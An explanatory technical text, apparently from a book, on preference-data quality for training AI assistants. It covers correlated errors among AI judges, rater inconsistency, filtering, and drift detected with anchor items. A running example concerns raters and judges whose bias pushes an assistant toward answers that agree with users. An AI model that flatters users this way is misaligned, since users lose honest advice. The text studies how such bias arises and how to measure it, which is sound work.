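A third-party guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes a test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's evaluations of the model. Anthropic gave four Claude models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what it would change and which provision was weakest. Mythos Preview began its answer with "yes" all 25 times.

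These answers show that the model consistently endorses the document, but they are much weaker evidence that the document is right. The same is true of human raters' answers once training has changed how they reflect. Suppose a principle is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a trained model endorses 95 per cent of sound principles and 90 per cent of faulty ones. An endorsement raises the probability that the principle is sound from 50 to only 51 per cent. Repeating the question adds little, because the same training shaped all the answers.

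Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this example. A rejection raises the probability that the principle is faulty from 50 to 67 per cent, because the model rejects faulty principles twice as often as sound ones. A model may also object because it misread the text or learned to appear independent, so people still have to examine its objection.

The company can test an AI judge's stated reason as it would a human rater's, by varying the detail the reason depends on. If the ranking reliably changes with that detail, the reason probably describes how the judge chooses. The reason could still be a bad one, and a developer may have trained the judge to be coherent.

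The company should also compare the principles the judge endorses with how it ranks answers, because the two may differ. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its ideals. The company could show the judge a version of the principles with one reversed, to test whether it would endorse almost anything.

### Two related judges with the same error

The company tests two judges from the same model family on 1,000 pairs of answers. The reference panel clearly prefers the supportive answer in 500 pairs and the cautious one in the other 500. For this test, the company counts a choice that differs from the panel's as an error, though the panel could be wrong. Each judge matches the panel on 800 pairs, and the two judges agree with each other on 900.

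If their errors were independent, they would agree on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

or 680 pairs. The extra agreement comes from shared errors. The judges are both right on 750 pairs, both wrong on 150, and each wrong alone on 50. When they agree, they are therefore wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent.

Goel and colleagues explain a measure called error consistency, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For these two judges, it is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Because the judges are equally accurate and have only two choices, this is also the correlation between their errors. Together they count as 2 / 1.69, or about 1.2, independent votes.

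Suppose that in all 150 shared errors the judges chose the supportive answer because it agreed with the user, while only half of the errors each judge made alone favoured the supportive answer. Each judge then picks the supportive answer in 65 per cent of the 1,000 pairs. If the company keeps only the 900 pairs on which the judges agree, hoping to improve the data, they pick the supportive answer in 600 of them, or 67 per cent. The bias gets slightly worse because the filter removes the balanced errors and keeps the shared ones.

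A third judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would disagree with the two related judges on 120 of their 150 shared errors. It would also wrongly disagree on 150 pairs that they had judged correctly. A majority vote would discard this information, because the two related judges would outvote the third every time. The company should send these disagreements to people instead. But if the third judge repeated half the shared errors, its disagreements would reveal only 75 of them.

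### A procedure for the advice company

The company should first record which models wrote the answers, supplied training data or labels, and served as judges. It can then avoid combining models that are obviously related. Developers often don't disclose their training data, and models from different families can make the same mistakes, so the company should also measure how much the judges' errors overlap on pairs of answers the reference panel has rated.

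Each judge should see every pair of answers in both orders, without the names of who wrote them. The company should report how often switching the order reverses the judge's choice, and keep the probabilities from both orders. It should also match the answers' lengths, because Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

Removing stylistic clues is harder. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to remove style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. In a separate test, paraphrasing did not reduce biased errors. Paraphrasing could also change the tone, which the judge should consider because it is part of what makes the café advice good or bad.

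The judge and the reference panel should then rate the same pairs. If the judge chooses the supportive answer 66 per cent of the time and the panel chooses it 55 per cent of the time, the difference on the score scale is about 0.46. Li and colleagues found that adjusting a judge with a held-out set reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt left it at 18.3. The company should calculate this difference separately for each type of decision, because a judge that rates loan decisions well may still favour agreement in family disputes.

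The judge's prompt should be final before anyone looks at the panel's ratings. Camuffo and colleagues warn that cheap labels make it easy to try many prompts until one gives the desired result. A prompt chosen that way may match the panel's ratings on the pairs used to choose it but not on new pairs.

### Cost and consistency

Camuffo and colleagues cite studies in which language models matched or outperformed crowd workers and experts on many labelling tasks, with large savings in time and money. An AI rater could label far more pairs than the company could afford to have people label. If the rater's version and prompt stay fixed, the company can use it to rate old and new answers under the same conditions. But the company may lose access to a rater it rents from a provider, as Li and colleagues did when Gemini 1.5 became unavailable during their work.

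The savings are most useful when a question has a definite answer. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on such questions, for example in mathematics, and more on subjective ones. Camuffo and colleagues advise against AI labels where experts disagree for meaningful reasons. The company could therefore use AI raters to check whether an answer covers the lease and follows the company's guidelines, and have people decide how strongly the assistant should challenge the user's plan.

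People should also check some comparisons on which every AI rater agrees. If 9 per cent of unanimous choices were wrong, as in Kohli's test, a random sample of 200 would contain about 18 errors. If most of those errors favoured the supportive answer, the company would have evidence of a bias that the raters' agreement had hidden.

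## Testing whether ratings are stable

Suppose a rater at the advice company picks the supportive café answer in March and the cautious one in April. Training may have changed her view, or she may have been nearly undecided both times. Before the company can claim drift, a systematic change over time in the ratings of comparable items, it needs to know how much a rater's choices vary when nothing has changed.

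Ordinary variation in ratings can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, compared with 34 of the other 46.

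A rater can have a fairly strong preference and still produce such figures. If she picks her favourite 80 per cent of the time, she agrees with herself on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of repeats. If she rated 20 pairs twice, she would change her choice on about six of them even if her preferences had not drifted.

Judgements of how similar two answers are can be steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which people rated similarity on a five-point scale, then rated the same answers again much later with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. Judging similarity is probably easier than deciding which answer is better, so the company should measure stability on the question it asks its own raters.

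### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They describe four kinds of response.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. People often give one to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. A rater who must choose between two equally good greetings may also be answering without a real preference.

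A constructed preference is one that people form while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. A rater may favour caution if she has just read about the user's savings, or support if she has just read about the user's brother. Both considerations are legitimate, so her answer carries some information, but it may not apply in other contexts.

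A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values. It tends to last, survive changes in wording, fit her related views and predict what she does. She may still be unsure about a difficult case.

These categories overlap, and the company cannot tell from a single rating which one applies. It has to ask the question again with a change that should not affect the answer.

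| Test | What changes | What an inconsistent result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Only the time | No real opinion, or two answers the rater finds nearly equal |
| Equivalent wordings | The words, but not the meaning | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Changed order | Which answer comes first | Choosing by position or taking shortcuts |
| Related items | The case, but not the value at stake | No settled position on that value |

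When a rater chooses between two answers, her consistency is the share of repeats on which she makes the same choice. When she scores answers on a 100-point scale, the researchers count two scores as the same if they are within a set number of points of each other, such as 15.

The tests work best together, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer agrees with herself on every repeat if the order stays the same and on none if it is reversed. A wording test has to change the phrasing without changing the criterion. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" mean the same thing, but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion.

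### Consistent raters who misread the question

A rater can pass all four tests while judging the wrong thing. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. If a rater at the advice company takes "helpful" to mean encouraging, she will choose the more encouraging answer on every repeat, in either order and under most wordings.

Survey researchers look for this problem with differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether groups that respond alike overall respond differently to a particular item. They also interview people about how they understood the question. The company needs both methods when raters have worked on the assistant for a long time, because training may have given them all the same mistaken reading of the question, and their ratings would then be very stable despite the mistake.

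### How often raters contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show them the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

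Neither dataset includes planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. They accepted pairs above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater.

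| Dataset | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers themselves thought that one prompt was more harmful. The published totals imply that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, just as the researchers expected. (The paper's main text and appendix define the categories differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.)

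The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent provide a fairer test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. On average, raters scored the first wording 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher who compared the prompts did not. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were only a point apart, but 22 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so some of these differences may be unrelated to wording.

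The PRISM figures are harder to interpret. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, 55 per cent of them inconsistent, without explaining why the main text has only 683. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 comparisons between different models' answers to the same prompt, so the larger set may consist mostly of these. A rater who scores two different answers 15 points apart is simply expressing a preference. The median rater's inconsistency rate of 56 per cent is close to that of the larger set and may have the same problem. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

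### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average, but the researchers had selected only pairs that differed by at least 15. The pairs therefore illustrate how people contradict themselves but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

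The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In a case classed as an artifact, a model had only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored that reply at 47 and 1.

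The classification depended partly on the topic. The researchers looked for non-attitudes on topics where they could not imagine anyone having a preference, such as greetings, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes.

These cases also may not show change over time. After the first exchange in each PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model, which could be identical. Some of the 44 prompts, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", seem to come from the middle of a conversation. The person may have scored both copies side by side, in which case the difference between the scores would be weak evidence of whether opinions last.

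Kirk and colleagues found a different set of 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers, nearly always in the same exchange. They did not select these cases for large differences. The median difference was one point and the mean was 5.8. Large contradictions therefore seem unusual when people see the copies together, though this doesn't measure how consistent ratings are after a delay.

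### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards permissive ratings. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was −0.65.

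However, the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgements. PluriHarms mixes mild and serious requests by design, so a rater who carefully distinguishes them will have high variance within a theme. A rater who scores by topic alone, giving every self-harm prompt 90 and every money prompt 20, will look very consistent.

The limits of the scale may also make strict raters look more consistent. A rater who scores everything near 100 would pass any test that only requires two scores to be within 15 points of each other. Dividing by the rater's own variance reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose a lenient rater scores three serious prompts on one theme 50, 70 and 90, and three milder prompts on another theme 10, 30 and 50. A strict rater judges them the same way but adds 30 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100, which gives 80, 100 and 100 for the serious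 prompts and 40, 60 and 80 for the milder ones.

On the serious theme, the ratio is 0.50 for the lenient rater and 0.24 for the strict rater, so the strict rater looks twice as consistent. On the milder theme, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.73, so the strict rater looks less consistent. The overall effect depends on the mix of themes. The appendices include no test for this effect, so the claim that unstable raters are more permissive remains unproven. Comparing raters with similar average scores, or leaving out scores near the ends of the scale, would test the claim better.

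### What filtering changes

Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to have reversed the majority judgement of harm for 11.3 per cent of prompts, although the paper reports 18.6 per cent. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called it harmful if most scored it above 50. Compared with using all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the judgement for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure appears to combine the two counts, which add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent.

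Some of these changes would probably occur whichever half of the raters the researchers removed. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts in PluriHarms, and a few votes can reverse the majority on those. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove a random half.

Filtering can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, though individual traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, so their filter may not exclude any one demographic group much more than others. But it would still exclude many of the more lenient raters, whose leniency may be sincere.

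The advice company could make its agreement bias worse by keeping only the raters who are most consistent on repeated comparisons. Suppose half its raters choose the supportive answer 95 per cent of the time, whatever the user's situation. The other half weigh each case, favour each kind of answer equally often, and pick the one they favour 80 per cent of the time. The first group agree with themselves on 90.5 per cent of repeats and the second on 68 per cent. If the company requires more than 75 per cent agreement, it drops the second group, and the supportive answer's win rate rises from 72.5 to 95 per cent and the score difference from 0.97 to 2.94.

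Kappa avoids this mistake by measuring agreement beyond what a rater's general leaning would produce by chance. Someone who chooses the supportive answer 95 per cent of the time regardless of the case would agree with herself on 90.5 per cent of repeats by chance, so her kappa is zero. The careful raters agreed with themselves on 68 per cent of repeats and would do so by chance on half, which gives them a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. A kappa of zero means that a rater's answers show no sign of distinguishing one case from another, though she may still be right to favour support.

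Nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues call its effect on preference models an open question.

### A low-cost test for the advice company

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between the two ratings of the same item and, if possible, collecting the repeats in a different session. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

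If each of the company's 120 working raters makes 400 comparisons in a round, repeating 20 of them per rater would add 2,400 ratings. The company should spread the repeats over a few days within the round, so that raters have little time to change, and reverse the order of the answers in half of the repeats. For a rater who agrees with herself 68 per cent of the time, 20 repeats give a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to justify dismissing her, but the panel's average would have a standard error of about one point.

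The company can test the wording without collecting extra ratings by randomly assigning half the raters the question "Which answer is more helpful to the user?" and the other half "Which answer helps the user more?" It can also mix related cases into the ordinary comparisons, such as a user who wants to leave a job to retrain as a nurse and one who has made no plans. An "I can't judge" button would reduce forced answers, and interviews with about ten raters could show whether they interpret "helpful" differently.

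The company should drop a rating when there is good evidence that it reflects no judgement. Examples include a choice between two interchangeable greetings and the choices of a rater who always picks the left-hand answer. If most raters reverse their choices on an item, the company should remove or revise the item instead of blaming the raters.

The company should reword the question when a change in wording shifts many raters' answers in the same direction, or when interviews show that raters understand it differently. If the supportive answer wins 65 per cent of comparisons under one wording and 52 per cent under the other, averaging the two would not show which wording measures what the company wants. The company could split the question into parts, as Coyne recommends, and collect new ratings.

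When raters disagree with one another but each answers consistently across repeats, orders and wordings, the company should keep the disagreement, provided they understand the question in the same way. It should usually keep weak preferences too. A rater who picks the supportive answer 60 per cent of the time may be weighing real considerations on both sides, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent that split. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on the stronger preferences because people repeated them more reliably, but doing the same here would remove many of the close decisions the advice company most needs to understand.

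Before removing any group of ratings, the company should fit the preference model with and without that group and compare both versions with the reference panel's judgements. If the filtered version favours supportive answers more than the panel does, the filter has probably selected raters for their bias towards such answers.

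## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Once the advice company knows how much its raters' labels vary within a round, it can check whether they have shifted between rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in raters' labels as a common fault in preference data and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. The company also has to find the cause of any drift, because it won't want its assistant to follow every change.

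### Five reasons an average can move

Suppose the answer that agrees with the user won half of all comparisons in round 1 and wins 62 per cent in round 4. The rate could rise without any rater changing their mind if the makeup of the panel changed. For example, if half the raters in round 1 choose the agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 60 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 50 per cent. If the first group makes up only a fifth of the panel by round 4, the overall rate rises to 56 per cent.

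The items may also have changed. A policy trained to be supportive probably writes better supportive answers in round 4 than in round 1, so raters with the same standards as before would choose them more often. The company may have rewritten its instructions, people in general may have come to expect something different from an adviser, or the rating work itself may have changed the raters.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | What has to stay the same |
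|---|---|---|
| Different raters | The people who stayed and the people who left, using their round 1 ratings | Items and instructions |
| Different items | A fixed set of pairs and each round's ordinary pairs, rated by the same people | Raters and instructions |
| Changed instructions | Old and new wording, assigned at random within one round | Items and the mix of raters |
| Wider social change | New raters in round 1 and new raters in round 4 | Items, instructions and recruitment |
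| Change through the work | New and experienced raters in the same round | Items, instructions and the kind of people in each group |

Following the same raters over time removes the effect of turnover, but it mixes the effect of the work with that of wider social change. Comparing them with new raters helps separate the two, because the new raters have lived through the same months without doing the work.

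The company must also know who gave each rating. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether ratings shifted because different people gave them or because the same people changed their minds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters.

### Designing anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed comparison that people rate again in later rounds, so a change in its ratings cannot come from the item. Scorers for NAEP, the national assessment of school pupils in the United States, similarly rescore answers from an earlier assessment to check how consistent scoring has been over the years. NCES, the federal agency that runs the assessment, expects agreement between years to be about as high as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. Agreement can be nearly 100 per cent on a simple mathematics question, while 60 per cent is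 acceptable on a complex writing task.

However, agreement is a poor measure of drift in preferences. If round 1 raters split evenly on a pair, a round 4 rater will agree with a randomly chosen round 1 rater half the time, even if 62 per cent of round 4 raters choose the agreeing answer (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.5). The company should compare win rates instead.

Close comparisons make the most sensitive anchors. A rise of 0.49 in the score difference raises a 50 per cent win rate to 62 per cent, but a 90 per cent win rate only to about 94. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that individual raters repeat close choices less reliably, but averaging over many raters evens out that variation while preserving any shift they share.

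Some anchors should come in mirrored versions. In the café case, the agreeing answer is also the encouraging one, so a higher win rate could mean that raters have come to favour either agreement or risk-taking. The company can write a second version in which the same user is fairly sure she should keep her job, so that the cautious answer agrees with her. The agreeing answer will gain in both versions if raters have come to favour agreement, but will gain in the first and lose in the second if they have come to favour risk-taking.

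The company should mix anchors into ordinary work without labelling them, and keep them out of the training data and the guidelines. A rater who recognises a pair may repeat her old answer, which would hide a real change. To avoid this, the company could divide 60 anchors into three sets and randomly assign each rater a different set in each of three rounds. It could then compare groups of raters, but not one rater's answers to the same pair. Anchors also go out of date, for example when the law on leases changes. The company should run new anchors alongside the old ones for a round, so that it can distinguish a change in raters from a difference between the old and new anchors.

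Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used an anchor to check whether an AI system had improved. Each of 63 researchers at Duke University rated six research ideas from the system and one human-written control idea from 0 to 10. The team then used those ratings to tune how the system selected ideas. An average of about three weeks later, the same researchers rated six ideas from the tuned system and the control again, without knowing in advance that one idea would return.

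The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher the second time, but the control rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each person's change on the control, the AI ideas were 0.16 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain disappears after accounting for drift. But the control's rise could also be chance (p = 0.12), so the study is better evidence of how an anchor can change a conclusion than of drift.

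The result also depends on the choice of anchor. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared both times. Without these repeats, ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.57 points, which implies that ratings of the repeated ideas hardly changed. Using the repeated ideas as anchors would therefore have left most of the gain. The controls came from published papers and scored much higher than the AI ideas, so they may be a poor guide to how ratings of AI ideas change. The researchers used one control per person to keep the survey short, and say that several would be better.

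### Criteria drift

Reading outputs can change the standard people use to judge them. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked its answers good or bad and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

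Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad answer they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more of the model's answers, they wanted to accept an answer if most of its entries were proper nouns. Raters who try to stay consistent can hide such changes. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to match earlier grades.

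Participants needed criteria to grade the answers but could discover those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this, because the criteria depended on the answers and a new model would produce different answers. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read students' work. The study shows that people revise their standards, but it was small and did not have people regrade a fixed set of answers later, so it doesn't show how far the standards move.

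Later evidence is mixed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the possibility that they were responding to those particular outputs rather than changing their standards. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and whose judgements drifted across rounds. In the Duke study, by contrast, the weight researchers gave to eight listed qualities, such as originality and clarity, did not change significantly. The fixed list may have helped keep their criteria stable.

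A rater at the advice company may at first expect an answer to cover the main risks of the café plan. After reading hundreds of answers that mention only one risk, she may accept one as enough. To detect this, the company can ask raters which answer they prefer and whether an anchor answer covers the main risks. If more of them say over time that the same answer covers the risks, they are interpreting the criterion differently. If they still say it doesn't but choose it more often, they are giving the criterion less weight.

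To test whether the outputs caused the change, the company can randomly assign new raters to read either mostly supportive answers or an even mix for a few weeks, then give everyone the same anchors to rate. Both groups would have had equal practice at rating, so a difference between them would suggest that the answers they read caused it.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tracked people's moral choices across up to five sessions. For each pair of invented patients, participants decided which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average.

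Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions.

Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled. In two of these pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient. For each pair, the researchers measured how often each participant departed from her most frequent choice. This response instability averaged between 6 and 20 per cent, and was higher for pairs in which the facts conflicted more.

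A figure of 20 per cent is higher than it may seem. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would score about 34 per cent over six showings, not 50, because the measure counts departures from whichever patient was chosen more often.

The researchers also fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session and measured how often models from different sessions made the same predictions, correcting for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12, though the researchers call it positive in one sentence). They then split participants at the median on both measures.

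| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable choices and stable model | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact they considered most important |
| Stable choices but changing model | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| Changing choices but stable model | 55 | Kept weighing many facts |
| Changing choices and changing model | 153 | Weighed the most facts and kept changing their relative importance |

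Each session's model is based on only 60 choices, so inconsistent answers can make the model change even if a person's values do not. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.65). Some of the 153 people who changed on both may have answered carelessly. As a group, the 153 spent less time on each choice than the 55 who changed only their choices.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Bradley-Terry models, each trained on one person's data, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who changed on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, but that model was less accurate than the Bradley-Terry models for every group.

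Some of this gap was unavoidable, because no model can correctly predict both answers when a person contradicts herself. The change in errors over time is better evidence of drift. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who changed on both measures, errors rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

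### Why choices could not separate reflection from fatigue

Participants who came to rely on one fact may have tired of the task and ignored the rest to save effort, or they may have worked out what they cared about as they made more choices. A developer should probably prefer their early choices if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out what they cared about. But a tired participant and a thoughtful one could make identical choices, because both could stop considering a patient's drinking and choose by years of life gained.

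People who kept weighing many facts are just as hard to interpret. They may not have settled their preferences yet, or they may believe that each decision about a kidney deserves fresh thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed, and that developers also need to collect people's reasons.

The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. Participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each fact had influenced them. These scores matched actual choices least well among people whose choices were stable (p = 0.05), probably because those people named more facts than they used.

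The advice company could get better evidence from an experiment in which a random half of its experienced raters write down the main risk each answer mentions before they choose. If those raters return to their earlier pattern, they had probably been taking a shortcut. If they consider the risks and still choose as they have recently, fatigue is a less likely explanation, though the company would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.

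### The cost of ignoring a switch

A preference model will become less accurate if preferences change and nobody updates it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about an assistant that keeps a record of one user's preferences. The assistant can ask a question before acting if the request is ambiguous, and the user can correct it afterwards. If the record clearly shows that the user likes Coke, the assistant will not ask whether they now prefer Sprite.

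The proof uses two actions over T rounds. One is correct before a switch and the other is correct from the switch onwards. The switch is equally likely to come in any round, and nothing the assistant observes reveals when it happens. In round t, the original action is wrong with probability t/T and the other with probability (T − t)/T. Even if the assistant always takes the action less likely to be wrong, it can expect about T/4 mistakes, or 25 in 100 rounds. If it never changes its action, it can expect about 50. If it learns from the first correction after the switch, it makes at most one mistake.

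If the assistant never uses feedback after acting, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If it updates after the first error following each switch in the user's preferences, it makes no more mistakes than there are switches. The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed between switches and that the assistant is never in doubt before it acts. It also assumes that the user responds to every mistake with enough truthful information to identify the right action.

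The experiments used simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. After a period of adaptation, an assistant with no memory completed 44.8 per cent of household tasks. One that could only ask questions beforehand completed 35.7 per cent, and one that learned only from corrections completed 68.3 per cent. In a shopping test, the assistant that asked beforehand scored 56.0 per cent and the one that learned from corrections scored 66.9 per cent.

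The advice company needs continuing feedback for the same reason, but it cannot assume that the feedback is truthful in the sense the proof requires. If the work has changed the raters, their new ratings may indicate a switch in preferences that users have not made.

### Separating the period from the work

In round 1, all the company's raters were new, and the agreeing answer won 50 per cent of anchor comparisons. In round 4, the company gives the same anchors and instructions to raters who have worked since round 1 and to newcomers who have not yet started. The agreeing answer wins 62 per cent of the experienced raters' comparisons and 53 per cent of the newcomers'.

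The newcomers' rate is 3 points higher than the round 1 rate, so the company attributes this difference to changes outside the work since then. The experienced raters' rate is 9 points higher than the newcomers', so the company attributes this difference to experience. On the score scale, the two differences are 0.12 and 0.37.

This calculation assumes that the company recruited both intakes in the same way and that events outside work affected new and experienced raters equally. A recession, for example, might worry a newcomer more than someone with steady rating work. The calculation also assumes that experienced raters did not recognise the anchors, and that the raters who stayed did not differ systematically from those who left. Even if these assumptions hold, the 9 points include the effects of practice as well as exposure to the model, and the 3 points may include some influence from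 AI assistants that newcomers use at home.

Selective dropout alone could produce the 9-point gap. Suppose 60 of the original 120 raters chose the agreeing answer 30 per cent of the time and the other 60 chose it 70 per cent of the time. If 37 of the first group leave and everyone else stays, the overall rate rises from 50 to 59 per cent, although no rater has changed. The period adds the other 3 points.

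To check this, the company can look at how the people who stayed rated the anchors in round 1. If they chose the agreeing answer 50 per cent of the time, like the whole group, they did not favour it more at the start. If they already chose it 56 per cent of the time, 6 of the 9 points were there from the start, and experience could explain only the other 3.

This check would miss people who left because their views were changing. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview a panel repeatedly. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) explains that panel data alone cannot show whether dropout has caused bias. It recommends refreshment samples, which are groups of new, randomly selected people who answer the same questions at the same time as the panel.

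The company can use new raters for this purpose if it selects them at random from the original pool. But the gap between them and the experienced raters still reflects both dropout and panel conditioning, the effect of earlier participation on later answers. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2011) discuss how to separate the two in *Nonparametric Tests of Panel Conditioning and Attrition Bias*. Assumptions about the sample design alone give only a range of possible effects.

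That range can be wide. Suppose a quarter of the original raters have left and their current choices are unknown. The rate for the whole original group would be 46.5 per cent (0.75 × 62) if those who left would never choose the agreeing answer, and 71.5 per cent if they would always choose it. The newcomers' rate is 53 per cent, so the effect of experience could be anywhere from −6.5 to 18.5 points. The company could narrow the range by paying former raters to judge the anchors again.

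The gap could also be partly chance. With 400 independent ratings per group, its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.53 × 0.47/400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The gap divided by its standard error, called z, is about 2.6, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. However, ratings from the same person tend to be alike. If each group has 20 people who make 20 ratings each, a correlation of just over 0.05 between one person's ratings doubles the variance. Then z falls to about 1.8, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 19 points. The 3-point difference between periods is even less certain, with a z of about 0.85 if round 1 also had 400 independent ratings.

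With the variance doubled, the company would need about 940 ratings per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 9-point gap. It should recruit more raters to get them, because collecting more ratings from the same 20 would increase the effect of clustering. It can also combine results from several intakes and check whether the gap grows with time on the job. If the full gap appears within a rater's first week, her initial training is a more likely cause than months of reading the assistant's answers.

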